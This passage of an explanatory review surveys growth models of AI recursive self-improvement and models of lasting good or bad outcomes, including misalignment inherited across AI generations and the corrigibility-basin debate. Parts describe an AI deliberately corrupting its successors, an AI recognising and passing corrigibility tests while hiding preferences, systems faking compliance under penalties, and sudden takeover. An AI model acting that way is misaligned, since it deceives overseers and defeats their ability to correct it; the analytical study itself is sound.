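An older explanation of the threshold uses the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats k as a return on investment for neutrons and asks what the corresponding number is for intelligence that a system puts into improving itself.

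Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. With the 57th layer in place, his team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last pull, with k at only 1.0006, the count kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

In an earlier blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky stressed how differently a pile behaves at 0.9994 and at 1.0006. The difference takes many generations of neutrons to show. After 1,000 generations, an initial burst has shrunk to 55% of its size at 0.9994 and grown to 182% at 1.0006. After 10,000 generations, the figures are about 0.25% and 40,000%. How soon anyone notices the difference therefore depends on how long a generation takes.

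The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because about 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast as it did.

Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 and self-improvement peters out. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and growth resembles that of the world economy, though perhaps faster. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and each generation is short. He places these cases on a spectrum and says he is not arguing by analogy.

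There are good reasons for that caution. In a pile, extra neutrons leave k unchanged because it depends only on the bricks and rods, whereas better AI could change the rate at which improvements lead to more improvements. The blog post adds that an AI system can't apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time, so its growth would be less smooth and harder to calculate than a pile's. The comparison concerns how quickly a single pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that it is not about the power of nuclear weapons.

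### Ord's theorem

Ord asks what it takes to reach a singularity when growth need not follow a power law. He replaces cA^p with a general function, f(A), and adds up the time spent at each level of capability. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive at every level so that A never stops increasing.

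If f(A) = A, every doubling of A takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. If f(A) = A log A, the doubling times shrink only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

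In continuous equations, growth of this kind occupies a narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity. The zone becomes much wider once the model takes account of the fact that AI improves in steps, from one system to its successor. If Aₙ is capability after n times round the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A², capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity by the end of the first step. The stepwise version never does, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite total. This holds for any f, so even very strong feedback can't cause a singularity if each step takes a fixed time.

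The generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once round the loop, therefore has to shrink. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of infinitely many loops add up to a finite total.
- The gains from those loops add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes that total, however many loops finish. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

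A singularity requires both conditions. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and each loop multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability then grows very fast, but there is no singularity because the loop times add up to infinity. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, capability reaches infinity in finite time, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, reaching a singularity after four years. But this requires rounds of improvement that take a day, then a second, and eventually a billionth of a second. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds are very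 short, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a fixed AI model, but the gains from any one kind would probably soon run out. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can partly avoid that delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

A minimum generation time prevents infinitely many generations of AI from fitting into a finite period. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into five years. With a minimum of one week, generations stop getting shorter after about 31, nearly five years in. If each generation still raises capability by a fixed percentage, growth from then on is exponential. Ord suggests that an explosion might go through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential growth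 at machine speed, and a plateau.

None of this makes RSI safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power.

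### How the choice of measure changes the curve

All these equations treat capability as a number, and Ord points out that nobody has agreed on which number to use. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line over time. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.

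The choice of measure therefore affects whether AI progress is faster than exponential, but it has much less effect on whether progress has a singularity. If A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. The choice does matter when one measure can rise without limit and the other can't. For example, if A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake, and the system becomes perfectly reliable in 2030, A goes to infinity that year, while the share of tasks the system gets right only reaches 100%. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has a similar weakness. It measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, so it could become infinite while the systems still lacked abilities that those tasks don't test.

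Data on past growth also cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without assumptions about the form of the equation, because the blow-up condition depends on growth at all future levels of capability. For example, suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every future date, though many people would think a singularity was coming.

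### Burtsev's reproduction number

Ord's analysis is about where growth ends up. A different question is whether a small improvement made today leads to larger ones later, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model to answer it. The model covers the whole system that produces new AI, including its human researchers. Capability, x, is a logarithmic measure of how cheaply the system can do a fixed set of research tasks. It changes according to

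dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

where r is the baseline rate of research, f(x) falls as research gets harder, and Φ is the boost from AI. The boost depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes a time τ to pass through testing, training and deployment before it makes research more productive.

Burtsev then considers a small lead, ξ, over the expected path. It might come from one extra good idea. If progress along that path has speed v, the lead changes according to

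dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vg · ξ(t − τ)

The first term shrinks the lead, because a system that is further ahead faces harder problems. The term's strength is σ, the rate at which progress gets harder. The second term adds to the lead, because the advantage gained a time τ ago now makes research more productive. Its strength is g, the feedback gain. Burtsev writes g as χa, where a is the gain AI could provide under ideal conditions and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process. Slow human review or a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers χ.

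The recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the two strengths:

R = g/σ = χa/σ

Small leads grow if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The speed of research, v, multiplies both terms, so it does not affect which is larger. If a company doubles its research budget and this doubles v, the boost from AI arrives twice as fast, but the company also uses up easy problems twice as fast. Extra spending would change R only if it also changed g or σ, for example by relieving a bottleneck and raising χ.

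This threshold is closely related to the one in the economists' models. If there is no delay and g and σ are constant, substituting x = log A turns Burtsev's equation into a power law with exponent 1 + g − σ. The feedback gain corresponds to λ and the hardening rate to β, so R is above 1 exactly when the exponent is above 1.

Burtsev adds a delay, τ, which limits how fast a lead can grow. A lead can't multiply by more than about R in each period τ, however fast research becomes. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a lead takes at least ten months to double. Just above the threshold, growth is much slower than that, and at first it may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary progress. Heavy spending can also produce rapid progress while R is below 1, which could be mistaken for growth above the threshold.

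Amplification also ends in this model, because Burtsev assumes that any research paradigm has a frontier, X, beyond which it can't go. As x approaches X, σ rises without limit and R falls toward zero. A new paradigm could push the frontier outward and start another round of amplification.

Burtsev illustrates the equations with scenarios that differ only in the potential gain, a. In all of them, he sets the frontier at 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the delay at six months. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to fit surveys of experts. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

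| Potential gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Between the first row and the last, the time to AGI falls by a factor of about 5 and the time from AGI to superintelligence by a factor of 160. Two people could therefore roughly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree widely about how soon superintelligence will follow. The numbers are not forecasts. Burtsev picked values that would produce different kinds of behavior, and he says that direct evidence doesn't yet determine the potential gain, the rate at which research gets harder or the way χ rises with capability.

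### Laboratories that amplify one another

Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an improvement at one can raise productivity at another. Suppose each unit of extra capability at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other in the next round. Without the link, one extra unit at either laboratory would shrink to 0.7 and then to 0.49. When they are linked and both start with one extra unit, each has 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after, so the pair amplifies improvements that would fade at either laboratory alone.

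Burtsev generalizes this to any number of laboratories by putting all the transfers in a matrix. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which improvements multiply per round once they have spread through the network. In one scenario, three laboratories that share their advances freely but put in 20% less effort than the baseline take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Three closed laboratories with baseline effort take 6.1 years, even though the leading one starts exactly at the threshold on its own. These parameters are illustrative too, but the principle doesn't depend on them. A regulator who measured the loop inside each company separately could conclude that every company was below the threshold and miss that the industry was above it.

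### Efficiency and capability

In models that count AI researchers by total output, quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform.

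Capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research effort. With fixed computing power and a fixed number of people, growth accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1, because the lower one controls the pace. If efficiency improves but capability lags, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If capability improves but efficiency lags, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labor doesn't grow.

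Using rough data from recent years, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be one of the biggest bottlenecks, and assumes that AI never fully automates research.

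### One threshold and a range of speeds

A single variable can have two stable states only if it falls when it starts just below the border between them, as the number of users did in the town where people needed two recommendations. In the models of AI research, capability never falls. Harder problems, duplicated effort and bottlenecks only slow its rise. Ord's requirement that f(A) stay positive at every level is enough to rule out a low stable state. If growth ends at a ceiling, that ceiling is the only stable state, and every run of the model eventually reaches it.

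Crossing the threshold changes whether growth speeds up or slows down, but close to the threshold this makes little difference for a long time. In the power-law table, the time to reach a million falls from 60 years to 28 to 15 as the exponent goes from 0.9 to 1 to 1.1. Burtsev's scenarios change just as gradually. With his settings, the peak value of R passes 1 when the potential gain is about 2.8. Without the six-month delay, which matters little at these speeds, his equation gives about 21 years from AGI to superintelligence for a gain of 2, 15 years for 2.5 and 11 years for 3, with no abrupt change around 2.8.

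Tadepalli's long-run formula gives a similar result. After a thousandfold increase in total research effort, returns of 1.07 would raise the percentage growth rate by a factor of about 1.6, and returns of 0.99 would lower it by about 7%. Returns of 2.2, near the top of Tadepalli's range, would raise it by a factor of almost 4,000. The growth rate therefore differs much more between returns near the threshold and returns far above it than between returns just below and just above the threshold.

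A forecast for a particular date can still have two peaks. Suppose capability in the power-law model stops growing at a million and nobody knows the exponent. After ten years, a run with an exponent of 1.5 has been at the ceiling for six years, while any run with an exponent of 1 or less is still below 150. Only exponents between 1 and about 1.18 give anything in between. Someone who thought values on both sides of that range were likely would reasonably expect either very advanced or fairly modest AI in year ten. But the two groups of runs differ only in when they reach the ceiling. The exponent is also a fact about AI research that would be the same in every rerun of history, so the two peaks reflect uncertainty about its value rather than a bimodal process.

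Small changes to the equations could produce two stable states. Anbar Jafari and colleagues include an equation for capital in which equipment wears out and returns on investment can increase with scale. If returns do increase, capital grows without limit above a critical level and shrinks below it. With a ceiling added, an AI industry that depended on such investment would either collapse or grow toward the ceiling. Two stable states could also arise if research stalled at the limit of one paradigm and only AI systems beyond that limit could find the next. This can't happen in Burtsev's model, because new paradigms come from outside. Neither change would make the two states a good future and a bad one, because the low state would be an AI industry that had shrunk or stalled.

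Outcomes could still divide sharply across a continuous range of speeds if people could supervise AI development up to a certain pace but not at all beyond it. The division would then come from how supervision fails, which the growth equations do not model.

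## Models with separate good and bad stable states

If people lose control only because AI develops too fast to supervise, they might regain it once growth levels off. Outcomes will stay divided between good and bad only if some variable besides capability reinforces itself. Human control might reinforce itself if people can use the control they have to secure more, and if losing some makes the rest harder to keep. The AI's goals might too, if each generation of AI shapes the goals of the next.

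A small example shows how speed comes in. Let c be the degree of human control over AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let it change each year according to

dc/dt = c(1 − c)(c − b)

Control rises toward 1 if it is above the border b and falls toward 0 if it is below. Suppose control starts at 0.5, and more capable AI raises the border from 0.3 to 0.7. If the border takes ten years to rise, control stays above it and continues toward 1. If the rise takes five years, the border overtakes control, which then falls toward 0. AI ends up equally capable in both cases, and only the speed of the rise differs. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping.

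Without self-reinforcement, speed doesn't affect where control settles. If control follows dc/dt = 1 − b − c, it settles at 0.3 in both the fast and slow runs. The numbers are invented, and the first equation has two stable states built in, so the example isn't evidence that real control behaves this way. That depends on whether some real mechanism follows an equation of the same form.

### Goals passed from one AI generation to the next

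AI systems can influence their successors' goals by writing training data, grading answers or designing the training process. Let m be the degree of misalignment in one generation, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let m′ be its value in the next. Mathematicians call a rule that turns one into the other a map. Here is one possibility:

m′ = m + m(1 − m)(m − 0.3)

Errors below 0.3 shrink from one generation to the next, and errors above 0.3 grow, so there are two end states. Another possibility is that in each generation, 2% of what was sound goes wrong and people repair 8% of what was wrong:

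m′ = m + 0.02(1 − m) − 0.08m

With this map, every start ends at 0.2. Both maps are illustrations, with numbers that come from no data.

| Misalignment at the start | First map, after 10 generations | First map, after 20 | Second map, after 10 | Second map, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

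The maps differ in how much of an error the next generation inherits. In the first, an extra 0.01 of misalignment near the border grows to about 0.012. In the second, an extra 0.01 always shrinks to 0.009, so differences fade. A smooth map of this kind can have two stable states only if it amplifies differences somewhere between them. AI systems that train their successors with little outside input might amplify differences this way. If companies build each new model mostly from human-written text and check it themselves, each model inherits less of its predecessor's error, and the second map is more plausible.

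The end state of the second map also shifts gradually as its parameters change. If people repaired only 4% of the errors in each generation, the end state would worsen from 0.2 to 0.33 without crossing a tipping point.

Even with the first map, lines of AI systems take time to separate into the good and bad states. A line that starts at 0.35 reaches only 0.44 after five generations. If capability levels off after a few generations, many lines could still be between the two states. RSI therefore contributes to this mechanism mainly by fitting more generations into the time available.

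Ord's warning that one unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors implies a different kind of map. Misalignment would jump from any level to a high one in a single generation and stay there. If the chance of this were 1% per generation, 26% of runs would be corrupted after 30 generations and 63% after 100. The runs would form two groups, but no threshold would separate them, and only the corrupted state would be permanent. This result depends on the jump being irreversible. If people could detect the corruption and go back to an earlier system, runs would keep moving between the two groups.

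### Is there a broad basin around corrigibility?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and helps them do so. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that such systems lie in a broad basin of attraction. The follow-up post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* recounts that he thought an agent would generally prefer to build others that share its preferences. An agent with a distorted copy of what people want would therefore pass on the distortion, which grows if later systems also make copying errors. As a map, this is m′ = m plus random drift, with no term that reduces errors.

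A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if its own copy of those preferences is imperfect. It can know that the overseer would want the copy improved without knowing exactly what the overseer wants, so errors should shrink. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critic's essay, quotes Christiano's comparison of AI systems "walking along the bottom of a ravine" with the balance beam that developers would picture if they feared any slip would be fatal. The ravine is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's ball on a beam. Christiano added the condition that the systems don't jump to a completely different part of the landscape, which a leap of the kind Ord describes would violate.

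Christiano's argument assumes something like the first map, with the border far enough from zero that ordinary engineering can produce a system on the safe side. Max Harms makes a similar claim for AI whose only goal is to empower the people in charge without manipulating them. He expects almost-corrigible systems to help people who try to make them more corrigible. Introducing an interview with Harms, Wilbin reports that Harms himself says essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, has followed.

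The critic accepts that developers and a cooperative AI could quickly fix every fault they can detect, but expects this process to stop before it reaches the important ones. The essay compares the task to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, with only a lake for testing. Lake tests can reveal leaks and drag but not how the hull will respond to waves that the lake never produces, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm represents the situation after an AI has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. The critic thinks current training makes the problem worse, because adding examples of bad behavior to the training data may remove the behavior but not its cause.

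This objection splits m into detectable and undetectable misalignment. Suppose misalignment starts at 0.25, of which tests can detect 0.20. Repeated correction removes the detectable part, so the tests no longer find a problem, but 0.05 remains. Whether this remainder shrinks or grows under new conditions depends on where the border lies under those conditions, which the tests haven't shown. The critic and Christiano can therefore agree that visible errors shrink but disagree about the end state.

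One reply is that each fault developers fix should improve the odds a little. The critic agrees, but thinks the benefit soon runs out. Another is that developers could keep training and testing the AI as its situation changes, so that it never faces conditions very different from those it was tested in. The critic answers that an AI with above-human ability could recognize a corrigibility test and pass it. That answer is strongest if the AI already has a hidden preference to protect. If the preference would only form gradually, continuous testing has a better chance of finding it early.

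The critic concludes that this route to advanced AI is "near guaranteed to fail". The critic reached this estimate by imagining many designs that would pass every available test and later go wrong, and concedes that searching for failures this way could exaggerate the risk. The argument gives reason to doubt that the basin is wide under new conditions, but it is too informal to measure the basin's width.

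According to the same essay, Yudkowsky originally thought of corrigibility as an AI's permanent understanding that it may be flawed, which involved no such basin. Developers would have to get that one property right in advance, and could then correct the others by trial and error. On this view, the first map might describe errors in an AI's other goals, but only while the AI remains corrigible.

To decide between the maps, researchers would need experiments that follow a trait through several generations of models. Even finding a broad basin would show only that people can keep correcting AI. It would not show whether they would use that power well or whether civilizations tend to converge on good values.

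### When people lose skills by relying on AI

The second mechanism starts with people. Those who leave work to AI get less practice, which makes them less capable and gives them more reason to leave work to AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this loop with two variables between 0 and 1, human capability H and the share of tasks people delegate, D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

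dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε lets some learning start from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others are already delegating.

For any K below 1, the model is bistable. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all capability. An unstable equilibrium lies on the border between the two basins. If α = β and γ = δ, and ε is small enough to ignore, people delegate 22% of tasks at this equilibrium when K is 0.5, 7% when K is 0.85 and 2.5% when K is 0.95. At K = 1 the equilibrium merges with the full-capability state, which loses its stability in a transcritical bifurcation.

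The paper's main result is a collapse in average capability near K = 0.85, although no bifurcation occurs there. The collapse appears in a simulation of 100 people, where random variation pushes people across a border that has moved close to them. Average capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Across other settings, the fall is steepest at values of K between 0.82 and 0.92. Park and colleagues also find that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI roughly doubles their final capability at K = 0.90, from 0.16 to 0.31.

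The researchers estimate K by dividing AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts and capping the result at 1. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. K is a parameter that the researchers set, since the equations don't model AI improvement. If AI improved until K reached 1, only the dependent state would remain in this model, so the distribution of outcomes would have a single peak at the bad one.

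Park and colleagues describe dependence as practically irreversible because relearning from nothing would take about 1/(αε), or 100/α with their value of ε. But in their equation, if people stop using AI completely, capability climbs from zero to half its maximum in only about 4.6/α, because each recovered skill speeds up further learning. Their sensitivity test fits this, since cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthens recovery only from 28 to 78 time units. In the model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating everything.

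The data support parts of the model better than the whole. For each of four skills, the researchers chose a forgetting rate to match a single measured decline, such as a 21% drop in how often endoscopists found precancerous growths after 12 weeks with AI assistance. Some rate will always fit a single decline. They also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and explained 95% of the variation across 15 countries with three parameters. But they entered each country's internet use as its level of delegation, so the fit doesn't test whether lost ability leads to more delegation. The scores also end in 2022, before most students had used a chatbot. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their decay rates but not yet the threshold or the two stable states.

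### A good state that disappears

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models changes in fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) and machine capability. Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, which in turn supports reasoning. Without AI, fluid and crystallized intelligence settle at about 88 and 105, respectively, on an IQ-type scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. AI can strengthen or weaken each link, and its effect rises steeply as machine capability approaches human capability.

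In one scenario, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. Lower knowledge then reduces reasoning, and as both fall, machines become more capable relative to people, which weakens that contribution further. When K₀, the part of the ceiling on machine capability that doesn't depend on people, rises to 11.98, the stable equilibrium vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation. Recovery from small disturbances slows as K₀ approaches that value.

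The bifurcation comes late in the decline. Solving the paper's equations gives a knowledge score of about 83 when K₀ is zero and about 33 at the bifurcation, which is more than four standard deviations below the mean. Anyone watching the scores would see a disaster long before the jump. There is also no bad stable state on the other side, because no equilibrium with a positive knowledge score remains and the scores fall out of the range the model can represent.

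Other settings lead to good or mixed results. Suppose AI weakens the persistence of reasoning by a proportion n and strengthens its contribution to knowledge by a proportion p. Both scores end below their levels without AI if p is less than n, and above them if p is more than 1.89 times n. For any p between those limits, people know more but reason less well than they would without AI. Another combination of settings makes both scores rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years.

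In this model, machine capability grows to a ceiling that depends on human ability and K₀. The analysis assumes that capability reaches this ceiling almost immediately, so K₀ is again a parameter set from outside the model. Jolakoski and colleagues based the human part of the model on an illustrative path of normal aging and varied AI's effects without fitting them to data.

### A threshold that the equations do not contain

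*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the loss of human skills with the decline in quality that can follow when companies train models on AI-generated text. Its variables are human cognition H, data quality Q and model capability M. Wu and colleagues assume that people with weaker skills write worse text, which makes worse models, which in turn affect people. They treat u, the degree to which people offload thinking to AI, as an external parameter. They report a transcritical bifurcation, with high capability stable below a critical value of u and a degraded state stable above it.

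The equations don't produce separate good and bad stable states. The first is dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r, where r is outside help such as education. It doesn't contain model capability, M, so there is no feedback from models to people. The equation for data quality, Q, adds a term proportional to H and subtracts one proportional to M. The equation for model capability adds a term proportional to Q and subtracts one proportional to M. With u fixed above zero, all three equations are linear, so they have exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium is always stable because better models lead to more synthetic text, which lowers data quality and then model capability.

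At that equilibrium, H equals (a(1 − u) + r)/(bu), which falls smoothly as u rises. The researchers place their threshold where data quality changes most sharply, but in these equations the curve is always steepest at the smallest value of u plotted, so their threshold depends on the range plotted. A different model could produce the collapse they describe, for instance if people offloaded more as their skills declined. The researchers present their model as a conceptual framework and do not fit it to data.

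### People and AI lineages that depend on each other

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the clearest split between good and bad outcomes, using an evolutionary model that tracks the size of the human population, the size of the AI population and the share of AI activity that helps people. AI systems in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. People then restore some of the systems, favoring those that have helped them. Helping uses an AI lineage's resources in normal times but makes the lineage more likely to be restored after a failure. If people identify the helpful systems perfectly and AI can't restore itself, natural selection favors a share of helpful activity equal to the chance of a failure divided by the cost of helping, so a 5% chance and a 10% cost give a share of 50%.

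A larger human population can restore more AI, which makes helping people more worthwhile, and more help lets the population grow. The same feedback can also make the population shrink. In one set of simulations, people survive as AI becomes abundant only if at least 32% of AI activity is helpful. With those settings, the formula gives a favored share of helpful activity of zero until people's capacity to restore AI is about twice AI's capacity to restore itself. The share passes 32% only when that ratio is nearly six.

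Lo and Zhao show two runs with the same parameters and starting conditions. In one run, five failures hit AI in the first human generation, which slows the growth of the AI population and gives the human population time to grow. Helpful activity passes 32% in the fourth generation, and the human population keeps growing. In the other run, only one failure occurs, AI multiplies faster, and the human population declines toward zero. Across 1,000 random sequences of failures, people win within ten generations in 52%.

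This process is bimodal in the strict sense, because the runs differ only by chance. A split this close to even also means that the starting point lies near the border between the two outcomes, like a launch of the messaging service with about 500 users. The two end states are unlimited growth and elimination, so they aren't equilibria at some finite size. Lo and Zhao prove conditions for reaching these states but don't classify a bifurcation. Population size is a crude measure of how good a future is.

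The split between good and bad stable states depends on AI's ability to restore itself. If AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population can no longer repair it after failures, so the AI population collapses and people recover. In this case, people cannot be eliminated in the model, though the two populations can repeatedly rise and fall.

A second self-reinforcing loop involves people's willingness to check which AI systems deserve help. Checking takes effort. If those who check keep a large enough share of the benefits for themselves, checking spreads to everyone once enough people do it, but dies out if too few do. If everyone benefits equally, those who check always do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out no matter how many people do it at first. The same population could therefore have two stable states or one, depending on how the benefits are shared.

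Stricter control doesn't always help. In one example, people limit the replication of AI systems that they judge unhelpful, but misjudge 10% of them. Systems that really comply outcompete the others only if the penalty cuts replication by between 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore people do better, and above it, systems that fake compliance do better because mistaken penalties hold back honest systems too much.

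Lo and Zhao did not fit any of this to data, and they call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their coupled simulations also assume that AI behavior adjusts immediately to whatever selection favors, although Lo and Zhao calculate elsewhere that such changes can take many human generations.

### AI capability in the four models

None of the four models includes RSI. In each one, AI capability is either fixed or changes for reasons other than AI's own contribution to AI research.

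| Model | What represents AI | What changes it | Outcomes under the same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Capability relative to people | The researchers set it | Two when it is below 1, one at 1 |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Machine capability | A ceiling set by human ability and an outside constant | One stable state, which can vanish |
| Wu and colleagues | Model capability | Data quality and synthetic text | One |
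| Lo and Zhao | Number of AI systems | Reproduction, with technology fixed | Two if AI can sustain itself and people start near the border |

Lo and Zhao come closest to modeling RSI, since their AI population multiplies itself, but the individual systems never improve. In the two models with two outcomes, the split comes from how people and AI depend on each other, with technology held constant. If these models are right, a split between good and bad futures doesn't require RSI. RSI might still change the odds by moving the boundary between the outcomes or by outpacing the human response, as in the example of control at the start. Nobody has yet combined one of these feedback loops between people and AI with a realistic equation for AI research, so it is unknown whether RSI would widen the split or leave only one outcome.

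### How far a system falls

A model can establish that a safe state vanishes without establishing what replaces it. Perrier's threshold model has this problem. It uses a normal form, the simplest equation that behaves like a given bifurcation close to the critical point. Far from that point, the terms that the normal form leaves out decide what happens. Take

dx/dt = μ + x² − kx³

where k is a small positive number. As μ rises through zero, a stable state near x = 0 disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation and the system moves to about 1/k. If k is 1, it stops near 1. If k is 0.01, it stops near 100. Close to zero, x³ is so much smaller than x² that the two systems look almost identical. Someone who had measured the approach to the bifurcation perfectly would still not know whether the jump would be a nuisance or a catastrophe. In Perrier's own formula, the system moves only a short distance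 just past the critical point, so extreme damage would have to come from extreme values of the parameter, such as a huge increase in computing power, and the bifurcation would contribute little.

A small event can also set off a large collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. In one of the paper's feedback loops, increased government surveillance provokes resistance from citizens, which leads to more surveillance.

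The messaging service that needs two recommendations shows how this could work. At a feedback gain of 2.5, it has 2,000 users and can survive the sudden loss of 1,000, because the border is at 500. If the gain falls to 2.05, it still has 1,250 users, but the border rises to 800. The same loss now leaves 250 users, too few for the service to survive. An observer would probably blame the sudden loss, but the fall in gain had already reduced the loss the service could survive from about 1,500 users to about 450.

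Kasirzadeh argues in words and through a scenario set in 2040, and leaves the threshold values and the mathematics of catastrophe theory to others. The account therefore shows how a collapse could build up, but doesn't establish that society has a second stable state to collapse into. If society recovers from each disruption before the next, or if institutions weaken without a feedback loop that speeds up the decline, the result could be a poorer and less free society that stays between collapse and utopia. The accumulative path could explain a peak at the bad end of the distribution, but it has no counterpart leading to good outcomes, so a peak near utopia would need a separate explanation.

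## Arguments about whether the value of the future is all or nothing

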